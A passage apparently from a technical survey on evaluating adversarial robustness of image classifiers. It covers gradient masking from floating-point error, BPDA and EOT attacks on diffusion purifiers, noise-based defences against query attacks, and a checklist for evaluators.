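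Under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, NES, which uses scores, needed more than twice as many queries on a ResNet-50 as RayS did here, and it failed more often. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but it suggests that a good search with labels can beat a plain gradient estimate with scores. Scores still help an attacker who searches, since Square Attack used them and needed far fewer queries than either. A defender who hides the scores and tests only with HopSkipJump could easily overestimate how much protection this gives.

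## When a gradient computed by backpropagation is wrong or uninformative

Even without sampling noise, a gradient from backpropagation can be useless, which nearly always makes the defence look stronger than it is. An evaluator counts an attack as successful only if the model mislabels the perturbed image, so on a deterministic model a bad gradient can't produce a false success, but it can make the attack miss adversarial examples that exist. The robust accuracy measured with any one attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

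### Rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient

The gradient can go wrong even in an ordinary classifier. Let $z_i$ be the logit of label $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Backpropagation computes the cross-entropy gradient as

$$g=(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so each wrong label should contribute $p_i(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y)$, which raises that label's logit and lowers the correct one. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. When the network is very confident, that is too few to keep the weights on the two gradients equal and opposite. The table shows the effect for two labels, where the margin is the correct logit minus the wrong one.

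| Margin | Exact probability of the wrong label | Computed $p_y-1$ | Computed probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| 110 | $1.7\times10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 20, the correct label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The first coefficient becomes zero, so the computed gradient contains only the wrong label's logit. The gradient's small size doesn't matter to PGD, but its direction may be badly wrong. For example, if an image has two pixels, with slopes of $(3,1)$ for the correct logit and $(1,2)$ for the wrong one, the true gradient points along $(-2,1)$. A sign step along it raises the wrong logit relative to the correct one by $3\epsilon$. The computed gradient points along $(1,2)$, which is perpendicular to the true gradient, and a sign step along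 it lowers the wrong logit relative to the correct one by $\epsilon$.

At a margin of 110, the wrong label's probability is also smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit number, about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so it underflows to zero and the whole gradient is then zero. Defensive distillation defeated FGSM on MNIST in this way.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the underflow limit at a margin of about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit arithmetic. The correct label's term disappears at much smaller margins, about 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. Switching to 64 bits therefore corrects the gradient at a margin of 20, but at a margin of 110 it restores only the wrong label's term. An evaluator can detect both errors by counting the images with a top probability of exactly 1 or a gradient of exactly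 zero.

### Rescaling the logits

One remedy is to attack the score gap, which involves no exponentials. Another is to shrink the logits before computing cross-entropy. In 2023, Yu and Xu proposed a loss called MIFPE (minimising the impact of floating-point errors), which is

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}=\mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\,y\right),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two largest logits and $T=1$. Backpropagation treats $\Delta$ as a constant. After rescaling, the two largest logits always differ by 1, so with two labels the wrong one has a probability of 0.27 whether the original margin was 20 or 110.

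The 2025 version, T-MIFPE, recalculates $T$ before each step. While the image is still correctly classified, it chooses $T$ to maximise the coefficient $(T/\Delta)(1-p_y)$. Yu and colleagues assume that the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, so that it matters least when the coefficient is largest. With two labels, the best value satisfies $T=1+e^{-T}$, which gives $T=1.28$. The coefficient is then only 3.5% larger than at $T=1$, which leaves little room to improve on MIFPE.

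The assumption of a fixed error is also only partly right, because floating-point numbers have a roughly constant relative precision. The assumed error limit in 32-bit arithmetic is $2^{-23}$, or about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, which is 58 times the coefficient at a margin of 20. But the computer can store that coefficient, $2.1\times10^{-9}$, almost perfectly. The large error comes from rounding $p_y$ to 1 before subtracting. If the code added up the wrong labels' probabilities instead, the gradient would stay accurate until underflow, without rescaling.

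The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the networks that Yu and colleagues tested with 100 steps of PGD. DLR (difference of logits ratio) divides the score gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, took at least 4,900 steps here.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Score gap | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
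|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-70-16 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | **65.87** |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | **39.77** |
| CIFAR-10, max-margin training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | **39.76** |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.06 | 30.08 | **29.22** |

Attacking with the cross-entropy loss nearly doubled the apparent robustness of the network trained with neural level sets, and attacking with any of the other losses revealed most of this overestimate. T-MIFPE and MIFPE differ by at most 0.19 points in these rows. Both overestimate the max-margin network's robust accuracy by more than seven points, so something other than rounding must be weakening the attack there.

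Rounding may not explain the smaller gains either, because adversarially trained networks tend to have small margins, at which 32-bit arithmetic is accurate enough. Rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong label. If the second-largest logit is 0.5 below the largest and the third is 2 below, ordinary cross-entropy gives the third label 22% of the second's weight. Here MIFPE doubles the logits, which reduces this to 5%, so the attack concentrates on the most promising wrong label. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help to separate the two explanations, since it reduces rounding error without changing the weights.

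### Imbalanced gradients

Even an exactly computed gradient can mislead an attack. An attacker can increase the score gap $z_{\max}-z_y$ by raising the strongest wrong logit $z_{\max}$ or by lowering the correct logit $z_y$. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks on which these two aims conflict and one term dominates the gradient.

One illustration of the problem uses a single input value that the attacker can change by up to 2 in either direction. Near the original value, the correct class's logit falls steeply as the value increases, while the wrong class's logit rises gently as it decreases. The gradient of the gap between the logits therefore points towards larger values, but the model still predicts the correct label all the way to +2. The attack would have succeeded at −2. The gradient is correct and gives the best direction for a tiny step, but the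 steep slope ends before the label changes.

Ma and colleagues measure the conflict with a gradient imbalance ratio. They keep only the pixels where the slopes of the two terms have opposite signs, and split these into two groups according to which slope is larger in absolute value. They then add up the absolute slopes of the score gap in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. For example, let the slopes of $z_{\max}$ be $(2,-1,3,3)$ and those of $-z_y$ be $(-5,4,1,-2)$. The third pixel is excluded because its two slopes have the same sign. The term $-z_y$ dominates the first two pixels, with a total of $3+3=6$, and $z_{\max}$ dominates the last, with a total of 1, so the ratio is 6.

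Following $z_{\max}$ alone fooled more images than following the full score gap on four defended CIFAR-10 networks with high ratios, but fewer on a network with standard adversarial training, where the ratio was low. The researchers therefore designed an attack called margin decomposition, which follows one term at first and then switches to the full score gap. Which term it starts with alternates across restarts. For 6 of 17 defences, the attack reduced robust accuracy by more than 2% compared with the best other single attack. The researchers identify label smoothing, which trains the network on softened labels, as a major cause of high ratios.

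The ratio does not predict how much a test has overestimated robustness, so it is only a warning sign. A more direct check is to run PGD on each term separately. If either term gives a stronger attack than the full gap, the evaluator should use margin decomposition.

### Defences without a usable derivative

Some defences process the image before the classifier sees it. Let $G(x)$ be the processed image, $v$ the classifier's gradient at $G(x)$, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of every output value of $G$ with respect to every input value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is

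$$g=J^{\top}v .$$

If $G$ rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, $J$ is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation almost always gives a zero gradient. The classifier may still be as vulnerable as it was without the defence.

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the defence's Jacobian $J$ with the derivatives of a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity, which returns its input unchanged, so the attacker uses $v$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the defence's output, as the gradient with respect to its input.

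For a defence that does have derivatives, we can calculate the effect of this approximation. A step of length $\eta$ along $v$ changes the loss by about $\eta\,v^{\top}Jv/\|v\|_2$, which is positive if $J$ turns $v$ by less than 90 degrees. If the defence averages the pixels in small tiles, for instance, $v^{\top}Jv$ equals $\|Jv\|_2^2$, which is never negative. BPDA wastes part of each step on patterns that the averaging removes, but it still makes progress.

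Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and remove it with a generative model, are harder to approximate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much they alter the image. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression left clean images nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers changed the images' structure, so the identity function approximated the purifiers poorly.

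But the size of the change on clean images can't be the whole explanation, because BPDA depends on how the output responds to a perturbation. A perfect purifier would leave clean images unchanged and still remove everything the attacker added, so its derivatives would be very different from the identity's. The same paper's maps of that response are more direct evidence. At many locations, purification suppressed or redirected a perturbation, though it seldom restored the original image.

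An evaluator can replace the identity with a network trained to imitate the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, tried this on a diffusion purifier with a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU-hours, largely because the training data consisted of purified images, and it covered only 100 test images. The purifier also produced visibly different outputs from the same input, which a deterministic imitation cannot reproduce. A second experiment used a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. That attack succeeded and took two days on two GPUs.

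### Averaging over a random defence

If a defence uses fresh random noise each time, one gradient describes only one draw of the noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average loss instead. As *VideoPure* (2025), a purification defence for video classifiers, explains, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L].$$

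The attacker runs the defence $N$ times, backpropagates through each run and averages the results. The error that remains depends on how much the gradients differ between runs. Let $s$ be the typical length of a single gradient's deviation from the average, divided by the length of the average gradient. The estimate's cosine with the true average gradient is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/N}} .$$

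This has the same form as the cosine for random probe directions, with $N$ in place of $q$ and $s^2$ in place of $d-1$. Each run gives a slope for every pixel, so the noise doesn't necessarily grow with the input dimension.

| Samples $N$ | $s=1$ | $s=3$ | $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

An evaluator can measure this accuracy without knowing the true average by computing two independent estimates, each from $N$ samples, and taking the cosine between them. This cosine is about $1/(1+s^2/N)$, which is the square of either estimate's cosine with the true average. For example, if the two estimates have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true average. If the cosine between the estimates is low, the attack needs more samples.

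Randomness seems to account for much of the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random noise the defence will use. The purifiers could not remove this attacker's perturbation, so the researchers conclude that the defences work mainly by evading effective attack directions. A real attacker doesn't know the noise in advance, so the test helps explain why the defences work but doesn't estimate their robustness in use.

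### Backpropagation through a diffusion purifier

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard example. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise,

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image survives. A diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is supposed to drown the perturbation without destroying the content of the image.

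Every operation in this chain has a derivative. The obstacle is memory, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of all 100 steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives a figure of up to 25 GB for only five denoising steps on images of 256 × 256 pixels. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 500 GB. Evaluators have used three ways around this, besides BPDA:

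- The adjoint method treats denoising as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Backpropagation through these steps fits in memory, but gives the gradient of a slightly different defence.
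- Checkpointing stores only the image after each denoising step. When the backward pass reaches a step, the computer runs that step again to recover its intermediate results. The gradient is exact except for ordinary rounding, and the price is extra computation.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared the adjoint method with surrogates of different lengths. They attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

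| Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 20 | **46.84%** |

Even a four-step imitation of the defence gave a better attack than the supposedly exact adjoint gradient of all 100 steps. In a second experiment, Lee and Kim replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version of ten steps, short enough for direct backpropagation. Both methods differentiated the same ten steps, but robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with backpropagation. The difference of 34.5 points must come from numerical error in the adjoint gradient.

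The same error can make a defence appear to improve robustness when it reduces it. SODEF, which adds a differential equation to a classifier, appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack's gradients were computed with the adjoint method. When they were computed by direct backpropagation, the defended model's robust accuracy was 49.28%, about four points below that of the classifier without the defence.

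### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 samples per step, which reduced robust accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, differences well within the reported spread of about 1.3 points. Robust accuracy under BPDA was 81.40%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argued that all earlier checkpointing code contained faults. Some evaluations averaged too few samples because they ran them one after another. Rounding in a common software library could make the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. Some code did not reproduce the forward pass's random noise, which has little effect on DiffPure but can matter for more complicated purifiers. They also found that the published code for DiffHammer,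 another attack, implemented the surrogate process incorrectly.

The most serious fault affects guided purifiers, which repeatedly compare the image they are denoising with the original input. The input therefore influences the result at every step, but ordinary checkpointing tracks that influence only through the denoised image. The guidance is often a gradient too, so the code also has to compute second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default.

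MimicDiffusion generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance receives no meaningful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but this fell to 25.78% when Kassis and colleagues included the gradient path through the guidance and took a majority vote over 128 purified copies. Evaluations of the defence in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) could have a similar fault, because the defence calculates the noise level from the input and treating that level as a constant leaves out part of the gradient.

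The table lists the DiffPure results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The studies used different numbers of images and attack steps, and sometimes different classifiers, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Source | Gradient | Rule for random outputs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BPDA | One purification | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 71.29% |
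| Lee and Kim | Surrogate, 20 steps | One purification | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Full, checkpointing | One purification | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected code | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected code | Majority of 10 correct | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected code | All 10 correct | 17.19% |

Most of the fall under the one-purification rule came from abandoning BPDA and the adjoint method. A good surrogate was already close to the full gradient. The corrected code did not lower the figure further, but it used only 10 attack steps, compared with 200 for Li and colleagues.

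The last two rows also reflect a change in the rule for counting an image as robust. Suppose a purifier leads to a wrong label for a given image in 20% of runs. The image has an 80% chance of counting as robust after one purification, but an 11% chance if all ten purified copies must be classified correctly. With a majority vote, it is almost certain to count as robust. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticises tests with a single purification and argues that requiring all ten to be correct is appropriate if an attacker can resubmit the same image ten times.

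This strict rule can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Kassis and colleagues check ten copies at every attack step and stop at the first error, so an image can be tested 1,000 times over 100 steps. Even if the perturbation had no effect, an image that the system gets wrong once in 500 runs would fail about 86% of the time. The evaluator should therefore save the final perturbed image and test it again with fresh noise. A majority vote is much less sensitive to this problem. Under majority voting, replacing BPDA with the full gradient lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure from 72.27% to 39.45%, and that of a guided purifier called GDMP from 53.52% to 16.8%. These drops are due to the better gradient, since the voting rule was the same.

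### Attacks designed for purifiers

Some researchers have tried to improve the attack's objective instead of its gradient. Wang and colleagues argue that EOT goes wrong by averaging over every purification, and their DiffHammer attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. DiffAttack adds losses at intermediate denoising steps to counter gradients that vanish or explode along the chain.

Kassis and colleagues reran both attacks with their corrected gradients and concluded that neither improves on the standard attack. Under majority voting, DiffHammer left 38.28% of images correctly classified on DiffPure, about the same as the standard attack, and 25.39% on GDMP, where the standard attack left 16.8%. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier behind DiffPure, DiffAttack left 42.21% and the standard attack 32.81%. However, DiffHammer did better than the standard attack on DiffPure when all ten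 copies had to be correct, leaving 10.16% instead of 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, which amounts to 18 of 256 images.

They also give a theorem that the attack acts on the diffusion model itself and steers it towards adversarial outputs. The proof rewrites the average loss as an average over all the paths that denoising can take. It doesn't show how far an attacker can shift those paths within a perturbation limit, so the claim that purification fails depends on the experiments.

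In the most damaging experiment, Kassis and colleagues passed the perturbation through adjustable smoothing filters, so that neighbouring pixels change together and the purifier's noise hides less of the pattern. Instead of an $\ell_\infty$ limit, they required a score of at most 0.05 on LPIPS, a neural network's measure of how different two images look. DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These figures aren't comparable with results under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, because this attack can change individual pixels by more than that.

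*TARO* (2026) repeated this attack on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a version of DiffPure again fell to 0.0%, while the paper's own purifier kept substantially more. The test averaged 20 samples per step, against 128 in the original CIFAR-10 attack, so repeating it with more samples would be a useful check on the new defence.

*DiffAttack* (2023) found that diffusion-based purifiers with few steps were easier to attack because their gradients were easier to compute, while very long diffusion processes damaged the image. If robust accuracy rises with the number of steps, an evaluator should check whether the gradient has become less accurate before attributing the rise to the extra purification.

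### A checklist for the evaluator

The order below puts cheap tests that can expose a broken gradient before expensive attacks that rely on it.

1. **Test the gradient itself.** Fix any random noise and compare the gradient with a two-sided finite difference along its own direction, through the whole defence. This catches missing guidance paths and adjoint errors. For BPDA the two slopes will differ, but the measured one should at least be positive. Count exact zeros and top probabilities of exactly 1 as well, and rescale the logits if there are many.

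2. **Plot loss and accuracy against perturbation size.** Run the attack at increasing values of $\epsilon$. A larger limit includes every smaller perturbation, so accuracy should never rise. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves the classifier with no information. If accuracy is still above chance there, the attack is failing. Plot the loss along the gradient for individual images too. A curve that stays flat and then jumps indicates masking, and a different loss or a larger first step may get past the flat region.

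3. **Increase the steps, restarts and samples.** Double each in turn until robust accuracy stops falling, as Li and colleagues did with DiffPure. For a random defence, also compare two independent averages of the gradient. A plateau shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving. Repeat the test with cross-entropy, the score gap, rescaled logits and each term of the score gap, because an attack with the wrong loss can level off far above the true value.

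4. **Compare with attacks that don't use the gradient.** Run Square Attack, and transfer adversarial examples from an undefended network. If either beats PGD, the gradient is misleading. If neither does, that is only weak evidence in the defence's favour, particularly when the defence is random or deliberately corrupts its outputs. Square Attack left 89.38% accuracy on a purifier that Lee and Kim designed themselves, perhaps partly because random outputs make it hard to tell whether a change has raised the loss.

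5. **Run AutoAttack, but don't stop there.** It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR, with Square Attack and FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The variety makes it a good default for deterministic models. On the max-margin network it found the seven points that PGD with rescaled logits had missed. But its gradient attacks depend on whatever gradient the evaluator's code supplies, so it inherits any error in that code. It can also be weak against random defences. In Lee and Kim's tests it left 63.60% on DiffPure, where PGD with EOT left 46.84%, and 59.53% on ADP, another purifier, where PGD with EOT left 33.48%. For such defences, run both.

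6. **Attack the defence's own mechanism.** Differentiate through every component if memory allows, with checkpointing where necessary. If it doesn't, use the longest surrogate process that fits, and try a shorter one to see how much the approximation matters. BPDA should be the last resort for a defence that has derivatives. Lee and Kim found that DISCO, which reconstructs each pixel with a neural network, kept 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA and 0% under an attack with the full gradient.

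7. **Combine the results image by image.** An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the combined figure is often lower than the best single attack's. For a random defence, retest each saved image with fresh noise, and report the number of purified copies and the rule for combining them.

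## Defences that corrupt gradient estimates

The operator of a deployed classifier can spoil a score-based attacker's measurements by altering the scores it returns, without retraining the network. The simplest way is to add a little random noise to the scores, or to the image before the network processes it. Other defences return scores whose slope points in a misleading direction.

### The error that output noise adds

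Suppose that the service's noise shifts every loss value the attacker calculates by an independent random amount with variance $s^2$. In the one-sided random-direction estimator, the noise in a probe changes the measured slope by about $s/h$, and the estimator multiplies this error by a direction of squared length $d$. Averaging over $q$ directions leaves a squared error of $s^2d/(h^2q)$. The noise in the shared value $L(x,y)$ adds the same amount again, because it shifts every slope equally and the average of $q$ random directions has squared length $d/q$. The total addition is

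$$\frac{2s^2d}{h^2q}.$$

Without noise, the squared error is $(d-1)\|g\|_2^2/q$. For large $d$, the two together are about

$$\frac dq\,\|g\|_2^2\,(1+r),\qquad r=\frac{2s^2}{h^2\|g\|_2^2},$$

so the attacker needs $1+r$ times as many probes for the same accuracy. The number doubles when $2s^2=h^2\|g\|_2^2$. A typical probe changes the loss by $h\|g\|_2$, and the noise in a difference of two losses is typically $\sqrt2\,s$, so this is the point at which noise and signal are equally large.

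The table gives the factor $1+r$ for a gradient of length 1.

| Probe size $h$ | $s=0.0001$ | $s=0.001$ | $s=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 3 | 201 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

With 100 directions on an ImageNet photograph, a factor of 201 reduces the cosine between the estimated and true gradients from 0.026 to 0.0018.

### Larger probes and more queries

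As the table suggests, an attacker can respond by increasing $h$. Multiplying $h$ by ten divides $r$ by a hundred and takes no extra queries, but it increases the curvature error. A probe with $h=0.01$ moves an ImageNet photograph by a distance of 3.9, about as far as many $\ell_2$ attacks are allowed to move it in total. The attacker then measures an average slope over a large region instead of the slope at $x$.

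Even so, an attacker can weaken the defence considerably by adjusting $h$. With a fixed $h$, doubling $s$ quadruples the squared error from noise. If the squared curvature error grows as $h^2$ and the attacker picks the best $h$ for each $s$, doubling $s$ only doubles the sum of the two squared errors.

The attacker's other option is to make more queries. Repeating each query $k$ times and averaging the answers divides the noise variance by $k$, but a budget of $Q$ queries then covers only $Q/k$ directions. The relative squared error is about $(d/Q)(k+r)$, which is smallest at $k=1$, so for estimating a gradient, new directions are always at least as good as repeats. The averaged baseline of Qiu and colleagues replaces the single noisy value $L(x,y)$ with the mean of all the probed losses, which roughly halves $r$ without extra queries.

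Repeating a query is more useful when an attack has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to keep a change or which half of a binary search interval contains the boundary, because one wrong answer can misdirect every later step.

### Noise on the scores

In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) derived a bound on the signal-to-noise ratio that also grows as $h^2/s^2$. They concluded that very small noise makes attacks impractical. On Inception v3 with $s=0.01$, they put the signal 106 decibels below the noise, a factor of about 40 billion.

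Most of that factor comes from their choice of $h=0.00001$. With $h=0.01$ it would be about 40,000, if the loss stayed roughly linear over that distance. The calculation also assumes that the noise is small compared with the probability whose logarithm the attacker takes. This assumption fails at their recommended noise level of 0.01, because the average probability of a wrong label was only 0.0003.

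Their experiments are better evidence. They ran a targeted NES attack on ImageNet with a limit of a million queries. Without noise, the attack succeeded on every image, but its success rate fell to 20% at $s=0.0001$ and 2% at $s=0.01$. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed for noise up to 0.02. P-RGF, which only had to cause a misclassification and could use a surrogate model's gradient, still succeeded on 56% of images against a ResNet-50 at $s=0.01$.

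On CIFAR-10 with $s=0.01$, averaging 1,000 answers per query raised AutoZOOM's success rate only from 19.6% to 29.7%. Averaging reduces the noise to about 0.0003, so this result fits the success rates measured without repeats, which were 42% at a noise level of 0.0001 and 31% at 0.001.

Rounding the scores to two bits reportedly left AutoZOOM's success rate on CIFAR-10 unchanged at 99.89%. This result needs an independent check, because such coarse rounding should hide the score changes that most small probes cause.

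The same amount of noise can have very different effects in different tests. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) added noise with $s=0.01$ to the scores of an ImageNet classifier, and NES still succeeded on 73% of images and the bandit attack on 58%. At $s=0.1$ the rates were 2% and 7%. The attack in Aithal and Li's test had to raise a probability that starts close to zero, which probably made the noise much more damaging to it.

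Noise on the scores can also change the predicted label. If the correct label leads the runner-up by $\delta$, noise reverses their order with probability $\Phi(-\delta/(\sqrt2\,s))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Park and colleagues divide by the variance $2s^2$ instead of the standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$, so their formula can permit too much noise. For a lead of 0.5 and a tolerated error rate of 1%, the correct value is $s=0.15$, but their formula gives $s=0.33$, which would reverse the order 14% of the time.

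Their adaptive tests show that a result can depend heavily on the attacker's optimiser. ZOO with the Adam optimiser failed against noisy scores even when it averaged repeated queries, but averaging succeeded with a Newton solver on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at $s=1$. Increasing $h$ helped ZOO only slightly against a defended MNIST network and greatly reduced its success on an undefended one.

### Noise on the input

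A service can instead add Gaussian noise to the image, which takes one line of code. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) call this Small Noise Defense in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. In the same year, Qin and colleagues published random noise defence (RND), which also adds noise to the input.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value and the loss is roughly linear, the noise shifts the loss by about $\sigma\|g\|_2$. Substituting this for $s$ gives

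$$r=\frac{2\sigma^2}{h^2}.$$

The noise multiplies the number of directions an attacker needs by a factor that depends only on the ratio of the noise size $\sigma$ to the probe size $h$. The gradient's length cancels because a steeper loss amplifies the noise as much as the signal. With $\sigma=0.01$, the attacker needs about 200 times as many directions at $h=0.001$ and three times as many at $h=0.01$.

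The noise also disrupts label-only attacks, since it can push an image near the boundary to either side. For an ImageNet photograph at a distance of 10 from the original, a probe sized by HopSkipJump's formula typically moves the image 0.00000017 along the gradient, while noise with $\sigma=0.01$ moves it almost 60,000 times as far in that direction.

Byun and colleagues tested the defence on 250 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and 20,000 queries. SimBA, one of the attacks in the table, adds or subtracts a pattern and keeps the change if the correct label's probability falls.

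| Attack | Output used | No defence | $\sigma=0.001$ | $\sigma=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Label | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Sign-OPT | Label | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| SimBA | Scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| Bandit, both priors | Scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

Clean accuracy fell from 76.13% to 76.10% at the lower noise level, to 75.47% at the higher one, and to 73.91% at $\sigma=0.02$. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 reduced clean accuracy from 91.34% to 90.57%.

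The bandit attack's higher success rate at the higher noise level probably comes from chance errors. A noisy classifier sometimes mislabels an image that the attack has barely changed, and a test that stops at the first wrong label counts this as a success. When the researchers averaged ten outputs per query, the rate fell from 16.4% to 9.2%, even though the attack used ten times as many queries.

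They also argue that averaging can't recover the noise-free output, because a network is nonlinear. Their example is the function $x\cdot x$, whose average under input noise is $x\cdot x+d\sigma^2$. For an ImageNet photograph and $\sigma=0.01$, the difference is 15. But this difference is the same at every $x$, so it cancels in any finite difference and leaves the gradient unchanged. The example therefore doesn't show that averaging distorts gradients, though it may do so in a real network.

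The table gives their results for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.01$, where the attacker takes the most common label among several repeats.

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **22.7%** | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | **29.3%** | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | **34.9%** | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | **46.6%** |

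Averaging lowers the attack's success rate at 10,000 queries but raises it by half at 200,000, so Byun and colleagues' conclusion that averaging does worse for the same number of queries does not hold at the larger budget. By then the attack has almost stopped improving without repeats but is still improving with 20, a benefit that an evaluator who stopped at 10,000 queries would have missed.

Search attacks that make large changes are also less affected by input noise than attacks that estimate gradients. In tests by Javeri and colleagues on CIFAR-10, RND with $\sigma=0.01$ reduced the bandit attack's success rate under an $\ell_\infty$ limit from 98% to 41%, but reduced Square Attack's only from 99% to 81%. Square Attack compares images that differ by the full perturbation limit in part of the picture, so its signal is larger.

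### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed random logit scaling in 2026. The defence multiplies all of an image's logits by one random positive number before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the logits' order, so the predicted label and clean accuracy stay the same.

The confidence, however, varies widely. Javeri and colleagues tested the defence with factors drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10. If the two leading logits differ by 2 and the others are negligible, the top probability is 0.73 with the smallest factor and almost exactly 1 with the largest. A small probe changes this probability far less than the choice of factor can.

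An attacker who receives all the probabilities can remove this randomness. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, multiplied by the random factor. Dividing one such difference by another cancels the factor. The DLR loss is a ratio of this kind, so an attacker can calculate it from the logarithms of the returned probabilities and get the same value every time, apart from rounding.

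Rounding may still protect the service. If two logits differ by 5 and the service multiplies them by 10, the lower probability is about $10^{-22}$. A service that returns three decimals would report this as zero, and the attacker would have to repeat the query until a small factor came up. An evaluation of random logit scaling should include this attack at the precision the service uses.

### Reversing the slope with AAA

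Random noise leaves the gradient estimate correct, or nearly correct, on average, so an attacker can reduce the error by averaging repeated estimates. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead makes the estimate consistently wrong. It adjusts the logits so that the loss follows the true loss over long distances but slopes the opposite way over short ones.

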